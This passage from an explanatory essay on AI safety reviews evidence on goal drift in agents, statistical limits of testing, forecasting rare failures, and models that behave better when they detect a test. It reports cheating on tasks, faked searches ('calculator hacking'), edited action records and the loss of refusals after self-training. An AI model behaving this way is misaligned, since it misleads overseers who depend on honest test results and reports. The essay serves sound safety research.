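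This is a good rule for planning, but it also applies to the goal above the report, which is something like "do what users ask". If the agent would abandon that goal on reflection, the rule implies that it should reflect. A less capable agent might behave well for years because it never thinks to check, and its alignment could then disappear suddenly when it gets better at planning. For this to happen, the agent has to follow the rule closely and have a main goal that it would reject on reflection.

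To test whether models follow the rule, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and the more capable GPT-4 to solve quadratic equations by trying factoring first and switching to the quadratic formula if necessary. They then cut each written solution off at many points and asked the model whether it should now change its approach. A model that followed the rule perfectly would answer yes only at the point where it had switched. GPT-4 answered yes more often just before it switched, which roughly fits the rule, while GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such increase.

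The second experiment tested how well models adapt a plan to new information. Each model repeatedly chose one of three levers with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, but no version of GPT-4 was consistently best, and none reliably settled on the best lever.

For the third experiment, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion. A model sometimes preferred card A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone could exploit these preferences by charging the model a little for each swap until it ended up with the card it started with. The researchers pointed out these cycles and asked whether the model wanted to remove them. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo and chose to remove them every time, across six ways of asking. GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes kept them.

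Lucassen and colleagues conclude that both risk factors seem to grow with capability, though they call the results very preliminary. They also offer a more hopeful reading of the card results, in which better models are approaching a stable set of preferences that includes accepting correction. The experiment can't distinguish between these readings. Removing an obvious inconsistency about cards is also very different from giving up on helping people, and a model could reliably fix such inconsistencies without ever being inclined to stop helping.

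In the equations experiment, different ways of asking a model whether to change its approach gave quite different answers, and the researchers had to choose one arbitrarily. They meant to use only equations that don't factor, but both equations in their sample transcripts do, so a model that switched methods in those cases wasn't correcting a failed plan. The claim about capability also rests mainly on a comparison of two very old models.

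Herd thinks the study was well designed for its time, but notes that it tested whether models move sensibly between subgoals and goals and didn't have them reason about their main goals. In September 2025, he could find no other experiment that directly approached his concern.

### Goals that change through memory

Later experiments give better evidence about what happens when agents remember and learn. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a programming agent work through a set of software problems three times and save the strategies it found useful. Nobody attacked the agent or tried to teach it anything bad. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With access to its saved strategies, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

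In another test, the researchers gave seven leading models hand-written records of past jobs in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, showing which actions had earned good feedback. A medical agent whose reassuring answers had earned good feedback told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. In more than 60% of the cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had worked well before but harmed the user or someone else with a stake in the result. Without the records, the models made no unsafe choices.

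The test had only 40 cases, and Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, so the 60% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. But the comparison shows that an agent can start acting as if it had a different goal without any change to the underlying model. The agent learned what earned praise and pursued that, which is the same kind of mistake the support AI made when it learned to stop complaints. This didn't require the agent to question its purpose, as SuperClaude does.

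An agent can also distort its memories as it rewrites them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can exaggerate a preference. For example, "she'd slightly prefer a morning flight" might become "she prefers mornings" and then "book only morning flights". An agent that checked only the latest summary would find nothing wrong with it. The paper proposes comparing the memory with a record of what happened. This would help in the flight example, but it is less useful when the agent remembers every event correctly and draws the wrong lesson.

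An agent can also pick up a changed goal from another agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models ran a simulated hedge fund with orders to maximise profit. They mostly kept to this goal under direct pressure to drop it, but when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the wrong direction. This is evidence against expecting an AI to correct its goals by default, since the models had the right goal in their instructions and still followed the weaker agent's example.

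Sometimes an agent drifts from its instructions towards its own values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that programming agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but were much less willing to give up security or privacy when told to. The agents drifted towards something good, so a believer in the basin could take some comfort from this result. But they were also disobeying, and the researchers warn that an attacker could exploit this by inventing a security problem in a program's comments.

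Developers can undo some of these changes by deleting the agent's memory, which is usually separate from the model. They would also lose whatever useful things it had learned, which gives companies a reason to delay. Correcting one visible mistake may not be enough either. In *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers changed two sentences in an agent's description of itself, let it build up 50 memories, then restored the original description. On one measure, its answers were still about 98% as far from the original ones as before the repair. The memories may have preserved the change, but they had added little to it, and the measure includes differences in wording, which can be harmless.

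Deleting memories doesn't help when an agent has retrained its own model. Shao and colleagues studied a computer-using agent that trained itself on tasks chosen to fix its recent failures. Before the training it refused harmful instructions and avoided fake websites that steal passwords, but afterwards it did neither. They also tracked other models through 200 steps of self-training and found that safety declined gradually. Regular tests could catch such a decline in time for developers to restore an earlier version. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) argues that an agent that keeps learning after release can also change abruptly, and that its new behaviour can then reinforce itself. Developers who test such an agent once a month could find it well behaved at one test and far off target at the next.

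## Why is the evidence thin, and what can tests show?

Developers can estimate how often an AI goes off target by running it many times and counting the deviations. This works well for common deviations but badly for the rare and serious ones that matter most for containment, even if the AI never changes after release.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose an AI deviates with probability p on each trial, and no trial affects any other. The chance that it gets through n trials without deviating is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−pn). This drops below 5% once pn exceeds about 3. After n clean trials, a tester can therefore rule out rates above 3/n with 95% confidence, but can't rule out anything lower:

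*95% upper bound on the deviation rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean trials*

An AI that doesn't deviate in a million trials could still deviate as many as 3,000 times in a billion actions, or it might never deviate. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor did not flag GPT-6 Astra at the most serious level. Assuming the monitor would have recognised such a case, that rules out a rate above about one in 18,000, but a billion tasks could still include 55,000 cases.

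Even this bound is optimistic, because test cases often resemble one another. If a million trials consist of 1,000 situations run 1,000 times each, and the AI either always fails in a situation or never does, the tester has only 1,000 independent trials and the bound is 0.3%. The test results also come from one version of the model. If the developer finds a failure and retrains the model, the new version has no test results of its own. Most of the old evidence probably applies to the new version, but nobody can say how much.

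Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Regulators want catastrophic failures of flight-critical systems to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running non-stop. NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish such low rates. They argued that running several separately written programs doesn't solve the problem, because testers can't show by experiment that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

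Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If someone starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance of it running for another 1,000 without failing is only about 50%. By the same reasoning, an AI that has taken a million actions without a deviation would have about a 0.1% chance of getting through the next billion without one. Littlewood and Strigini thought that other evidence, such as how engineers had built the program, could add some confidence but not enough for targets this extreme.

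AI developers do have the advantage that they can run millions of trials in parallel, and they don't need one-in-a-billion reliability for everything. Under the expected-disaster model, a developer who makes most deviations reversible can tolerate a higher deviation rate, and needs far fewer trials to show that the AI stays within it.

### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

Testers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the AI came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query (input text) might produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries might both get safe answers in a test, but if the elicitation probability of a harmful answer is one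 in a million for the first and one in 50 for the second, the AI came much closer to failing on the second.

The researchers begin by estimating this probability for each of several hundred test queries. They then look at the highest values, because much of the risk comes from a few bad queries. A larger set of queries is more likely to include a really bad one, so the highest value rises as the number of queries grows. Finally, they extend that growth to the number of queries expected after release. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, the statistical theory of extreme values suggests a curve of this form:

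*−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)*

The constants C and k come from the ten riskiest test queries. In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent from −8 to −4. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 10⁻², and one in 100,000 will have at least 10⁻¹. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the harmful behaviour about 10% of the time, yet a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no harmful answers.

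Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly tracked a single harmful sentence or keyword, because they could read its probability directly from the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query counts they tried, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

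The researchers also forecast how often an assistant would make misaligned choices, which are closer to the deviations that matter here. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for the assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how often the worst instructions would produce the misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no misaligned answer in the test set had been more likely than the alternative, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

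The method assumes that future queries will resemble past ones and differ only in number. This is reasonable for a chatbot that gets much the same questions every month, but much less so for a superhuman system, because people will give it jobs that no earlier system could do. Someone also has to specify the behaviour in advance, so the method can't predict a kind of deviation nobody has thought of.

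### Getting rare failures to show up sooner

A more recent paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), reduces the number of trials by testing an unsafe version of the model, made by altering the model's internal activity. The method collects harmful answers from the unsafe version, then corrects for how much likelier that version was to give them than the original. Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and each of those answers is 10,000 times less likely from the original. The estimate for the original is 10% ÷ 10,000, or one in 100,000. Getting one harmful answer from the original itself would have taken about 100,000 attempts.

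In their experiments, this needed 10 to 20 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling to give about the same estimates. They also showed that a single attempt can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer. When they tried each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

A seemingly minor change of wording could matter even more. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but for a paraphrase with the same meaning it was 19%. This is a problem for any forecast that relies on future queries resembling past ones, since two queries can look almost identical to a person and carry very different risks. Angell and colleagues could still forecast the worst case well for a whole population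 of queries by sampling enough of its variety. Their method needs access to the model's internals and a judge that recognises harm, and they tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason first.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance of a rare event without internal access by breaking it into a chain of less rare ones. If 10% of queries produce a fairly bad answer, 10% of those a worse one, and 10% of those a terrible one, the chance of a terrible answer is one in 1,000. The tester searches near the bad cases at each stage, so 200 trials can be enough. So far the researchers have used this only for answers that run far too long or repeat themselves. They also generate their queries artificially and warn that the results don't estimate how often anything happens in real use.

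### Replaying real use

OpenAI gets more realistic queries by replaying real conversations through an unreleased model, as it did with its staff's coding tasks. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this predicts misbehaviour after release, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a type of misbehaviour became noticeably more or less common, the replays predicted the direction 84% of the time.

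The biggest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, mainly because the replay software didn't behave like the real product. Changes in what users asked contributed much less. If the software had imitated the product perfectly, no forecast would have been off by more than about 2.5 times. So the assumption that next month's queries resemble last month's held up well here. Williams and colleagues caution that it might not hold for a model with substantially new abilities or tools.

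The 3/n bound also applies to replays. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

### When the AI recognises the test

Running more trials doesn't help if the AI behaves differently in trials. Ordinary safety tests are easy for a model to recognise, and researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and say which came from tests. For every conventional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. In replayed conversations, its signs of test awareness were much closer to those in real use.

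If a model suspects it is being tested, its rate of misbehaviour in tests can be higher or lower than in real use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of test runs and misbehaves in 2% of all test runs. If it never misbehaves when suspicious, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 10% of runs, and its rate in real use could be 20%. If it misbehaves only when suspicious, its rate in real use could be zero.

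Models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave. OpenAI researchers found the opposite in a study described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations in real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

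The results depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings respected them 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The latter presumably mistook the warning for one of those instructions. This looks like the same test on which GPT-5.6 Sol worked around 64% of the barriers it met, so that figure may well overstate how often Sol does this in real use. However, the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

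Newer models seem to be getting more sensitive to signs that they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting way to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. With an added sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and the author calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that wasn't designed as a trap, so its low cheating rate on obvious traps may not mean much.

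Anthropic has found similar signs inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards. In 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that test awareness had shaped one of its choices. The figure was 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the company's other results for test awareness.

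Counting how often models write that they suspect a test would miss much of their awareness of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained probes that could tell test questions from real conversations using the internal activity of six openly available models. The models mentioned a test in at most about 6% of their answers, and the probe readings barely predicted which ones. The probes may have partly detected that exam questions look different from chat, but a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one. The researchers also note that an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

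Developers have to make release decisions despite thin evidence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2's misalignment risk is low, but complains that the company's judgements about whether a model crosses a risk threshold ultimately rest on "vibes".

### From safe tests to dangerous opportunities

Even realistic tests would leave out the situations that matter most. Finding out whether an AI would abuse control of a power grid requires giving it that control, and if the AI does abuse it, developers may not get to try again. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the central difficulty in making an AI's motives safe. Developers have to train and test the AI on safe inputs, where it has no chance of doing catastrophic harm, and then rely on it to behave well on dangerous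 ones.

Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given the chance, even though the friend has never had the chance. People also landed on the moon without being able to practise the whole mission first.

The range of safe tests shrinks as AI becomes more capable. A conversation is a safe test for present models, but it might not be for one that could talk almost anybody into almost anything. No superhuman system exists yet, so developers can only test weaker models, whereas aircraft engineers can test the software that will fly.

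Researchers could fake the opportunity, for example by giving the AI a simulated power grid that it believes is real. Carlsmith doesn't think developers can count on this, because an AI smarter than they are would probably notice. Even Astra, which isn't superhuman, often considered whether AISI's fake internet was a simulation. Researchers might do better by changing the AI's beliefs directly through its internal activity. Carlsmith also distinguishes training an AI on such tests from using them only to check it, because training is much more likely to teach the AI to hide its bad behaviour.

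If the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone, developers can study how well its good behaviour carries over from one safe setting to another. Carlsmith imagines a button that gives an AI extra computing power, which would help with almost any task. Developers train the AI never to press the button when talking to fans of American football teams, but leave a few teams out of the training. If it also doesn't press the button with fans of the held-out teams, it probably won't with fans of the Miami Dolphins, whom it has also never encountered.

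The step from safe to dangerous inputs may differ in kind, though. Controlling an electrical grid gives an AI more power, unlike talking to a new group of fans, and some people who behave well without power behave badly once they have it. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to make a model more capable only while it has no dangerous options, and to test the stronger version thoroughly before giving it any. That way, they at least avoid changing the AI's mind and its opportunities at the same time. He remains quite worried that developers can't entirely avoid a step into the unknown.

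### Do current models tell us anything about superhuman ones?

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from 2023, takes the most sceptical view. It argues that the classic fears about AI concern systems that can plan and deceive as people do, and that language models aren't such systems. If so, their good behaviour is almost no evidence about whether those fears are justified. The essay predicts that language models will stay both safe and limited however large they become, but that developers will eventually find a design without the limits. The same change would remove the safety, perhaps without anyone noticing.

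One commenter called "nearly no data" overstated. They agreed that ordinary chatbots' lack of catastrophic misbehaviour is weak evidence about stronger systems. But researchers can also deliberately build a model with a known flaw and study its behaviour, which may teach them much more than watching ChatGPT. The essay's author conceded that the title might have been clickbait, but mostly stood by it.

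Since then, agents built on language models have invented people to vouch for malicious code and edited records of their actions. These are small examples of the planning and deception that language models lacked, according to the essay, so it is harder to argue that current models belong to a different class. The bad behavior that makes these models more relevant is also evidence against the optimists' view.

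One argument for relying on trends is that neighbouring generations of models are similar. In the OpenAI study, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model was about as accurate overall as making predictions by replaying conversations. Fixes also carry over to somewhat larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The methods worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

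But a trend depends on what developers do. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan tested how often models earn a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. So nobody should expect this problem to disappear just because models improve. Trends also can't predict new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. Data on older models' rates would not have revealed it, but replaying conversations with the new model would have.

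The optimists' evidence is therefore strongest for the next model, used in roughly the same way as the last, and gets weaker with each step beyond that. Garriga-Alonso hopes that each generation can supervise the next. This has the advantage of relying only on short steps, but testers would have to check each one afresh.

### Three experiments that would help

Developers could run Carlsmith's button experiment now on several generations of models. They would train each model to leave a useful but forbidden resource alone, then give it new kinds of work, including work with much more authority. The important measurement would be how often each model leaves the resource alone at its first opportunity, before any correction. If newer models did better even when the change was large, that would be evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations. If they did well with new topics but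 badly with new authority, a good test record would be a poor reason to give a model control of a power grid. Neither result would prove anything about a superhuman model that was hiding its intentions.

A larger version of Hsu and Arnesen's comparison would show how far to trust the tests. For every new model, developers could measure the same behaviour in tests and in matching real work, then repeat the tests with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed. If the gap between test and real-work results were small and steady, developers could correct their figures for it. If its size or direction kept changing between generations, apparent improvement might be mostly an effect of the tests.

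Self-monitoring needs its own experiment because most of the tests above measure how often a model deviates, not how often it catches itself. Researchers could plant slips and slightly wrong goals, like the calendar agent's, in a model, then ask a copy with the same fault, an older model and another company's model to find them. If the copies caught wrong goals about as often as slips, the worry about shared faults would look exaggerated. If they caught the slips but approved the wrong goals, as the argument about shared training predicts, developers would know not to rely on copies to find wrong goals.

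This experiment is also practical, because every trial contains a deviation and researchers don't have to wait for one to occur. If a monitor caught all 300 planted faults, the 3/n rule would give 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of faults of that kind. Showing a catch rate of 99.99% would take 30,000 planted faults, all of them caught. The hard part is planting faults that resemble the ones training produces by accident, since the faults researchers know how to plant may also be the ones a monitor can detect.
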